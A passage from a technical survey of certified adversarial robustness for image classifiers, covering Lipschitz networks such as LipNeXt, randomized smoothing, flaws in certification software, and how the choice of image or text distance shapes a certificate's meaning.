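2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R, move some channels one position up, down, left or right, and multiply by Rᵀ. A channel that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other.
3. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix, add a constant vector, and replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

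Rearranging the entries of a vector preserves its length, and the absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1, so the whole block is 1-Lipschitz. After the last block, the network combines each channel's values across the grid by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

Shifts replace convolutions because a convolution generally does not preserve length. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

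The optimizer stays on the set of orthogonal matrices and uses two to four terms of the exponential series after I, depending on the step size. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Tiny truncation errors accumulate, so the optimizer resets all singular values to 1 after each pass through the training data. The loss, EMMA, is a variant of the one above that adapts the offset to the strongest competing class for each image.

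The table compares LipNeXt with the best earlier Lipschitz networks. BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections, while AOL and SLL rescale their weights to keep each layer's constant at or below 1. "Generated" means training also used images from a diffusion model. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each Euclidean radius.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
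|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | SLL | 236M | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
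| | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, generated | BRONet | 68M | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 512M | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the largest LipNeXt models improve most over BRONet at the smallest radius. When trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, AOL has higher certified accuracy at radius 108/255 than either LipNeXt model, but much lower clean accuracy. In the same setting, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small data set, and adding generated images reversed it.

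On ImageNet, they trained separate models for radii of 36/255 and 1. LiResNet, an earlier network, is trained with a penalty on an estimate of its Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, certified at 36/255 | Clean, certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
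| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt leads the BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point and uses about 23 times as many parameters. At a radius of 1, it leads LiResNet by about eight points. In tests with 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 kept rising with width, from 22.9% at 1,024 channels to 30.0% at 4,096. Adding depth beyond 32 blocks helped little.

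*LiST* came out later, in July 2026, but it aimed for well-calibrated confidence and scored 63.1% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, about ten points below LipNeXt's 73.2%.

The bound can be useful at this scale. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 36 grey levels, or every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by about two thirds of a level. For four out of five CIFAR-10 test images, a single run of the best LipNeXt model gives the correct label and a proof that no change within this radius can alter it.

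### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing provides a Lipschitz bound for any existing classifier f, whatever its architecture. It adds Gaussian noise η to the input, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and considers how often each class comes out:

p_c(x) = probability that f(x + η) = c.

The smoothed classifier picks the class with the highest p_c. The only requirement is that f be measurable, which means that these probabilities exist. (For text, randomly deleting tokens can take the place of noise.)

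Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable is at most z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) implies that the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ.

To see why, let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets label c, and move x by a vector δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, among all sets of inputs that noisy copies of x hit with probability p, a half-space facing away from δ loses the most probability through this move. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, so a copy of x lands in the half-space when this number is at most σΦ⁻¹(p). After the move, the number has to be at most σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖. Any other set does at least as well, and therefore

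p_c(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides shows that the transformed score falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Swapping x and x + δ shows that it rises by at most the same amount.

The argument doesn't require f to be continuous or the domain to be compact. Averaging in this way makes even a classifier that is discontinuous everywhere uniformly continuous on all of Euclidean space, with a bound that depends only on σ. But averaging doesn't create margins. If f assigns two labels in very narrow alternating stripes, each label has probability about one half at every point, so the guaranteed radius is close to zero.

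Suppose class A has probability p_A at x and the runner-up B has p_B. A change of length r lowers A's transformed score by at most r/σ and raises B's by at most r/σ. Class A therefore stays ahead as long as r is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or 0.73. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives a simpler formula that replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A), or 0.64 in this example.

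The transformation matters most when the classifier is confident. For σ = 1, the plain probability p_A also has a Lipschitz bound, √(2/π), or about 0.80. If p_A = 0.99, this bound guarantees that p_A stays above one half only within a radius of 0.61, while the transformed score gives a radius of 2.33. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, no method can certify a radius larger than R from the same two probabilities, because for any larger radius some classifier with those probabilities has an adversarial example.

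The noise is much longer than the change it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 photograph is typically about 28 long, while the certified radius is 0.64. This works because random noise rarely points towards the decision boundary. But the underlying classifier still has to recognize very noisy images, and a larger σ increases the radius only if p_A doesn't fall too far.

In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so the software labels many noisy copies and computes a lower limit for p_A that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.5, even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000, and 2.17 with a million. At this confidence level, up to one certificate attempt in a thousand may overstate the radius. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and note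 that the computation required has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 test images.

Smoothing nevertheless certifies more at large radii. By 2019, smoothed classifiers had reached 45% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, about twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. But smoothing takes thousands of network runs per image, while LipNeXt gives a deterministic certificate in one.

### What a Lipschitz limit costs

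A limit on the Lipschitz constant can prevent a ReLU network from representing the required classifier. For example, the two-unit ReLU network for |x| has two weight matrices whose norms multiply to 2. If each norm must be at most 1, the same design gives only |x|/2.

Sorting the hidden values instead of applying ReLU solves this. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), and sorting puts the larger number first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, so the output is exactly |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1, and sorting never increases distances. LipNeXt's absolute values are equally expressive, because two orthogonal matrices, one before and one after, can turn them into sorting in pairs.

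Brau and colleagues describe two general results about approximating 1-Lipschitz functions. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that sorting networks with limited weights can approximate every such function on a compact set as closely as desired. Their proof uses the largest change to any coordinate as the distance and does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb later proved a similar result for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections. Both results cover functions with a single output, and the case of several outputs is open.

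Two classes need only one output. If they are a distance D apart, a 1-Lipschitz network that approximates the distance-based score g to within ε classifies every image in them correctly under any perturbation smaller than D/2 − ε. The Lipschitz limit itself need not reduce accuracy in this case, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy must have other causes, such as the number of parameters, the training method or the amount of data.

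Bubeck and Sellke studied the number of parameters in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Their theorem concerns models that fit noisy training labels more closely than the true relationship would, which means that they have memorized some of the noise. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input values and p the number of parameters. For inputs of length about 1 that satisfy an isoperimetric condition, such a model has, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

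√(nd/p).

The exact bound also depends on how much noise the model has memorized, and contains logarithmic factors.

The proof compares the number of functions in a family with the probability that any one of them fits the label noise. Under the isoperimetric condition, the outputs of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L vary by only about L/√d across most inputs. The probability that these variations match the noise in n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so it is likely to contain one that matches the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

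With as many parameters as examples, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Lowering it to about 1 takes roughly nd parameters, or 150 million for CIFAR-10. von Berg and colleagues' limit on the average distance to the boundary leads to the same number. LipNeXt's models for CIFAR-10 have between 64 million and 512 million parameters, so some are below this number and others are above it.

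However, the law gives only a necessary condition, so a huge network can still be very steep. A small network can also be smooth if it doesn't memorize noise.

More training data raises certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, the tenth doubling takes 512 times as many new images as the first. Generated images can replace new photographs and are easier to obtain. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255.

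Brau and colleagues cite an estimate of the limit on accuracy under attack, without certificates. The best CIFAR-10 model reached 74%, using 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Extrapolation suggests a ceiling of about 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach.

### Certificates and computer arithmetic

These certificates are theorems about real numbers, but computers round their calculations, and certification software can contain bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found two programming errors and a rounding problem in the software that Leino and colleagues had published for their globally robust networks, and could exploit all three.

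One of the errors explains the false certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58. The software estimated each layer's norm by power iteration, dividing the vector by its length after every step. To avoid dividing by zero, it first added 10⁻⁹ to the length. If the length is much smaller than 10⁻⁹, the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm is far too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which barely affects the outputs. The software then computed a tiny Lipschitz constant. Attacks succeeded within the supposedly safe radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

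The other error made the software certify any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. The rounding problem appeared in a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸. The computed Lipschitz constants rounded to zero, so the software certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration. Each round of Gram iteration replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values. After n rounds, the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is an upper bound on the original matrix's norm. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, whose true norm is 1, the bound falls from 1.35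 to 1.13, 1.05 and 1.01 in three rounds.

The verified certifier achieved a certified accuracy of 95.40% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. These figures are at most 0.22 percentage points below the original software's for the same models. However, computing the Lipschitz bounds for the CIFAR-10 model took 19 hours.

Even this certifier assumes that the network calculates with real numbers. Rounding can change a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no usefully small Lipschitz constant can account for it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the verified certifier produced false certificates for networks running in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For normally trained networks, the false certificates had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, too small to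 matter. A search among 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual radii.

Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. With real numbers, the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause rounding errors. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an 8-bit image within the radius that received a different label. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

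To account for rounding, Murray requires a larger margin that also covers the largest possible rounding error within the radius. In 32-bit arithmetic, this lowers certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors against a more precise run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The correction does not lower certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic, but it leaves no certificates in the 16-bit format float16.

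The method covers only fully connected networks with simple activations such as ReLU, which excludes LipNeXt. LipNeXt is also trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds even more coarsely than float16. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, including training.

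## Which distance should be used for images?

The choice of distance should depend on which changes the classifier has to withstand, because a certified radius covers exactly the changes that are small in that distance. Distances between pixel values suit faint noise, whether random or deliberate. For a tilted or moved camera, an angle or a shift in pixels is a better measure. The margin certificate works with any of these distances, as long as the score function's Lipschitz constant can be bounded in the chosen one. As Brau and colleagues point out, its derivation doesn't require a particular input metric.

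### Two pixel distances and the factor √n

For two images x and y with n pixel values each, Euclidean distance and maximum distance are

‖x − y‖₂ = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²) and ‖x − y‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

Euclidean distance adds up changes across the image, so a large change to one value can count as much as tiny changes to thousands of values. Maximum distance depends only on the largest change to any one value, so faint noise over the whole picture counts as small, while turning one black pixel white counts as the largest change possible.

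Each distance limits the other. For any change v,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖v‖∞.

The Euclidean distance between two images is at least the maximum distance, with equality when only one value changes, and at most √n times the maximum distance, with equality when all n values change by the same amount. Similar constants link any two norms on a finite-dimensional space. If keeping the Euclidean distance between inputs below δ keeps the output change below ε, then keeping the maximum distance below δ/√n does too. The same functions are therefore uniformly continuous under both distances, and the same sets are compact, so the Heine–Cantor theorem applies equally to both.

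Lipschitz constants and certified radii do depend on the choice. A constant of L for Euclidean distance can become √n · L for maximum distance, which is why Luo and colleagues label some constants with two norms, one for inputs and one for outputs. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.4:

| Permitted change | If one value changes | If all values change equally |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance up to 36/255 | 36 grey levels | 0.65 of a grey level |
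| Maximum distance up to 8/255 | 8 grey levels | 8 grey levels |

Changing every value by 8/255 produces a Euclidean change of 1.74, more than 12 times 36/255. A 1-Lipschitz network's certificate at Euclidean radius 36/255 therefore does not cover most attacks that change each value by up to 8/255. Conversely, a certificate for maximum distance 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, because a larger Euclidean change could be made entirely to one value and exceed the maximum distance.

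In an 8-bit image, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 covers one-level changes to as many as 1,296 values at once. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, √n is 388, so if all values change, the same radius guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.09 of a level each. The factor √n grows without limit as resolution increases.

### Where pixel distances and people disagree

In a 32 by 32 pixel image whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel changes the 96 colour values in one column from one extreme to the other. The maximum distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, and the Euclidean distance is √96, or 9.8, about 69 times 36/255. If the image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift reverses every value, and the Euclidean distance is 55.4, the largest possible in the cube.

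Rotation has a similar effect. Turning a 32 by 32 pixel image by 1° moves a point near the corner by about 0.38 of a pixel. At a sharp edge, this can change a pixel value by almost 100 grey levels, yet people hardly notice the rotation. Larger rotations, which people also handle easily, can change the label a network assigns. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) gives an example in which a baseline model mistook a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker.

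Images a small distance apart can also differ in meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of 19 in Euclidean distance. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that keeps the label "goldfinch" under every change of this size is unaffected by the noise, but it also mislabels the pineapple. The same problem arises in any image collection with small objects, since covering one changes few pixels.

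Images that are close in maximum distance can also look different to people. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

### Classifiers that are too stable

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's label while the correct label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the correct label changes but the model's label does not.

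The researchers started with 100 MNIST test digits. For each digit, they looked for a training image of another class that came close to it after small rotations and shifts, then used that image to alter the digit, keeping the result within a fixed distance of the original. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of original and altered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

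With a maximum distance of 0.4, the automated method succeeded for 37% of the digits and the manual one for 88%. At 0.3, they succeeded for 21% and 26%. When the method instead limited the number of changed pixels, it succeeded for 55% and changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

One of the tested models had a certified accuracy of at least 87% at a maximum distance of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand. The certificate's proof was correct, but the certified radius included changes that turn one digit into another.

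Other robust models had the same weakness. On the digits that people relabelled after automated changes of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a model designed to resist attacks, agreed 8% of the time. Agreement fell steadily as models were trained against larger changes, and even models trained against changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. Rotating and shifting images during training improved agreement, but not to the level of an ordinary network.

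Under the maximum distance, certified radii are useful only below 0.5, because every image in the cube is within 0.5 of uniform grey. A classifier certified at radius 0.5 for two images must therefore give both the same label as grey. For MNIST, the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between classes lowers the limit to about 0.37.

A model can nevertheless score well on the test set with such a large radius, because MNIST digits are unusually uniform. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general but is fairly predictive in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4. A model can rely on this number and ignore the shape that people read.

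A distance would remove the conflict if it were aligned, meaning that every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, choosing the nearest example would classify every image correctly, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With any other distance, there is at least one image for which any radius small enough to exclude every change of meaning also excludes some harmless changes.

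These experiments date from 2020 and used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which models withstood large changes. For CIFAR-10, the usual radii are still 8/255 for maximum distance and 36/255 for Euclidean distance, well below the changes known to fool people. Training against small changes may even bring a network closer to human judgement, as Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues found in 2025 for image encoders trained against changes of 4/255 (*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*). Excessive stability is thus a reason to limit the radius rather than to give up robustness.

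### Certificates for rotations and shifts

A geometric certificate describes a change to an image by the few numbers that produce it. Let g(θ) be an image rotated by the angle θ. Software computes each pixel of g(θ) by rotating the pixel's position back by θ and taking a weighted average of the four original pixels around that point. The weights vary continuously with θ, so the network's scores F(g(θ)) do too. The range from −10° to 10° is compact, so the scores are uniformly continuous in θ on that range by the Heine–Cantor theorem. The range is also one-dimensional, so twenty intervals of 1° cover it, whereas covering the whole image cube takes vastly more balls.

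The difference between two angles is a metric on angles, but it does not give a metric on images, because most pairs of images are not rotations of each other. Averaging pixels during rotation also blurs the image, so turning it by 10° and back does not restore it exactly, and the distance would not be the same in both directions. The certificate therefore covers a curve of images through the original rather than a ball around it.

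This curve is awkward to verify. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls the problem intrinsically much harder than verification for pixel distances, because pixel values depend on the angle in a highly nonlinear way. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, handle it by enclosing the curve between straight lines. For each small interval of angles, their method, Super-DeepG, does the following:

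1. It computes every pixel's value at a few sampled angles and finds one line below these values and one above.
2. It bounds how fast the gap between the pixel value and each line can change with the angle. This bound, L, is a Lipschitz constant.
3. It divides the interval, of width w, into N equal parts and measures the gap at the middle of each part. Elsewhere in that part, the gap can be smaller by at most L · w/(2N), so the method moves the lines outwards until they enclose all possible values.
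4. It passes the region between the lines to a standard network verifier, which tries to prove that the correct class has the highest score throughout.

The table gives some of the results. The first three rows use 100 test images each, and the last two use networks trained specifically for geometric certificates and up to 10,000 images.

| Images | Transformation | Correct without it | Certified |
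|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST | shift up to one pixel along each axis | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° either way | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| TinyImageNet | rotation up to 5° either way | 26.0% | 13.0% |

These certificates cover changes far larger than the pixel radii certified for Lipschitz networks. For the CIFAR-10 network in the third row, Super-DeepG took under eight seconds per image to certify 65%, while the earlier method DeepG needed about 40 minutes per image to certify the same share. On MNIST, narrowing the intervals from 6° to 1° raised the certified share from 86% to 98%, because straight lines fit a short piece of the curve more closely.

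Each certificate covers only the transformation it was made for, so a network certified for rotations may still fail when someone adds faint noise or changes the scale. Robustness to one transformation also does not readily carry over to others. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports a design change that made networks much more robust to shifts but did not significantly help with rotation or scaling.

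### The cost of moving brightness

Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material that can move between pixels. Each move is measured as the amount of brightness times the distance it travels, and the distance between two images, W₁, is the smallest total needed to turn one into the other. Pixel values are usually scaled to add up to 1. If a row of three pixels has all its brightness in the first, (1, 0, 0), moving it to the second pixel gives a W₁ of 1 and moving it to the third gives 2, while the Euclidean distance is √2 in both cases. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel gives a W₁ of 1, however many sharp edges it contains, as long as no brightness leaves the frame.

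For images with the same total brightness, W₁ is a true metric. If software first rescales images of different brightness to the same total, W₁ is no longer a metric, because the distance between an image and a dimmed copy is then zero. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. They divided all pixel values of the MNIST test images by 30, which left each image at distance zero from its original, and a network trained to withstand Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. Uniform continuity cannot help here, because a score function that is continuous in the rescaled distance must give an image and all its dimmed copies identical scores, and ordinary networks do not do this.

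Hu, Salman and colleagues require changes to an image to preserve its total brightness and keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The images with a given total brightness form a closed and bounded set, so the domain is compact. The Wasserstein distance W₁ between two such images is at least half the sum of the absolute pixel differences, and at most that half-sum times the longest distance across the grid. The same functions are therefore uniformly continuous under W₁ as under Euclidean distance.

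*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certificates for the Wasserstein distance W₁. It describes the difference between two images by how much brightness flows between neighbouring pixels. If the distance between pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, W₁ is the smallest possible sum of the absolute flows. A certificate for the sum of absolute changes to the flows is therefore also a certificate for W₁, and randomized smoothing can provide one by adding noise to the flows.

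Adding noise to the flows also damages an image less than adding noise to the pixels. Moving brightness between two pixels inside a k by k square doesn't change the square's total brightness, so only flows across its border affect the total. The variance of the total is therefore proportional to the border's length, 4k, instead of the area, k², as it is with pixel noise. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the best median with flow noise was 0.000223, meaning that half of the test images were classified correctly with a certified radius at least this large, each at 95% confidence.

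These radii are very small. A radius of 0.0132 lets an attacker move 1.3% of a digit's brightness by one pixel. Shifting the entire digit by one pixel requires a radius about 76 times as large, and for CIFAR-10 the factor is in the thousands. Wasserstein distance is appealing because it treats slightly shifted images as close together, yet these certificates do not cover shifting a whole image by even one pixel.

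Known attacks don't rule out larger certified radii. Levine and Feizi found that the median radius of a successful attack on their MNIST model was about a hundred times the median certified radius. But part of that gap may be due to weak attacks. The attack in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at radius 0.005, where an earlier attack had left it at 65.6%. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports that smoothing has also had limited success on time series.

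In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) compute a deterministic certificate, without random noise. The image is an affine function of the flows, so they merge this function into the network's first layer. Existing verifiers can then check the network with flows as its inputs. For MNIST, the inputs are 1,512 flows instead of 784 pixel values. Many combinations of flows would make some pixel negative, and excluding these can enlarge the certified radius but takes more computation.

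Some certificates use Wasserstein distance to measure how far a whole collection of images moves, for example when colour or brightness changes. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses it this way to guarantee a minimum accuracy on the changed collection, not a stable label for each image.

### Distances learned from human judgement

A learned perceptual distance compares images by their embeddings, the vectors that a trained network computes from them. DreamSim combines the embeddings of three networks, and its developers tuned it on human judgements. In each test of the NIGHTS collection, people saw a reference image and two variations and chose the variation more like the reference. In 96.2% of cases, the variation they chose is also the one closer to the reference under DreamSim.

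Its distance is 1 − cos α, where α is the angle between two embeddings. This is not a metric. For embeddings at 0°, 45° and 90°, each of the two shorter steps has distance 0.29, but the direct distance from first to last is 1, which breaks the triangle inequality. Croce and colleagues use the square root instead:

d(x, y) = √(1 − cos α) = ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ / √2,

where e(x) is the embedding scaled to length 1. This satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is still only a pseudometric, since two different images can have the same embedding and thus distance zero.

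If the embedding e is continuous on the cube, the cube stays compact under d, because images that converge in pixel distance also converge in d. By the Heine–Cantor theorem, every score function that is continuous in d is then uniformly continuous in d. Such a function must give equal scores to images with equal embeddings, as a classifier that works directly on e(x) does. If that classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L as a function of e(x), it gives y the same label as x whenever d(x, y) < margin/(2L).

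However, the guarantee is only as good as the distance, which comes from a neural network that someone can attack. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) changed the reference images in NIGHTS to make DreamSim choose the wrong variation. DreamSim's agreement with people fell to 46.3% for Euclidean changes of up to 0.5 and to 0.9% for changes of up to 2. In another test, changes of up to 1 moved ImageNet photographs an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from the originals, which is as far apart as visibly different images are. A valid certificate based on such a distance can therefore fail to cover an image that looks identical to the original.

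LipSim replaces the embedding network with a 1-Lipschitz one trained to imitate DreamSim, and scales its output f(x) to length 1. The distance 1 − cos α then equals 1 − f(x) · f(y), and changing x by δ alters it by

|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(y)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ · ‖f(y)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

A Euclidean change of 0.1 to an image can move the perceptual distance by at most 0.1. The choice of which of two variations, a or b, is closer to a reference image also has a certified radius. This radius is the difference between their perceptual distances from the reference, divided by ‖f(a) − f(b)‖, where f is the embedding. If the distances differ by 0.2 and the embeddings are 1 apart, no change to the reference smaller than 0.2 can reverse the choice.

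The version with the highest certified score at 36/255 agreed with people in 82.9% of cases. The share of choices that were both correct and certified was 66.4% at radius 36/255, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. Always choosing the first variation would score 50% at every radius if the answers are evenly balanced, because that choice never changes. By this standard, the certificates are informative only at the smallest radius.

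A Lipschitz bound keeps nearly identical images close together, but it does not keep different images apart. An embedding that sends every image to the same vector has Lipschitz constant 0 and is useless as a measure of similarity. Agreement with human judgements is therefore as important as the bound, and Croce and colleagues object that LipSim loses too much accuracy on unaltered images to be practical.

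Their alternative starts from CLIP, an image and text model, and trains its image encoder so that changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value move the embedding as little as possible. A variant of the method instead trains the encoder to classify attacked images correctly. The table shows agreement with people on NIGHTS before and after training, without any tuning on human judgements:

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Attack, maximum distance 4/255 | Attack, Euclidean distance 3 |
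|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP, stable embedding | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| CLIP, attacked classification | 91.0% | 79.1% | 79.7% |

Robust training improved the CLIP encoders' agreement on both unaltered and attacked images. In the LipSim experiments, the version with 85.6% agreement on unaltered images had 61.8% under an attack of Euclidean size 3. The trained CLIP encoders did better on both measures, but they have no certificates.

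## Which distance should be used for text?

When distance counts edits, two different texts are always at least 1 apart, so every classifier is uniformly continuous and uniform continuity is no evidence of robustness. A useful guarantee has to put an upper bound on the modulus of continuity ω(k), which is the most the scores can change after at most k edits.

A bound on the effect of one edit gives a bound for any number of edits. An attacker who makes k edits can make them one at a time, and each edit changes a score by at most ω(1), so ω(k) ≤ k · ω(1). The Lipschitz constant of a score is therefore the largest change that a single edit can cause in any text. Suppose no single edit changes the lead of one class over another by more than 0.4. A text whose top class leads by 1 then keeps its label under any two edits, because the lead is still at least 0.2.

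### What counts as a small change

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. The strings "abcdef" and "bcdefa" differ at all six positions, but their Levenshtein distance is only 2, because deleting the first "a" and adding one at the end turns the first string into the second. Both distances can count characters, tokens or whole words.

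A synonym set lists the permitted replacements for a word. A text is close to the original if every word is unchanged or replaced by one from its list, no matter how many words have changed. Embedding distance instead compares vectors, such as the averages of the word embeddings in two texts.

The table shows what happens when "The film is good" becomes "The film is not good". The last row assumes that every word embedding has length 1.

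| Distance | Texts that count as close | Effect of inserting "not" |
|---|---|---|
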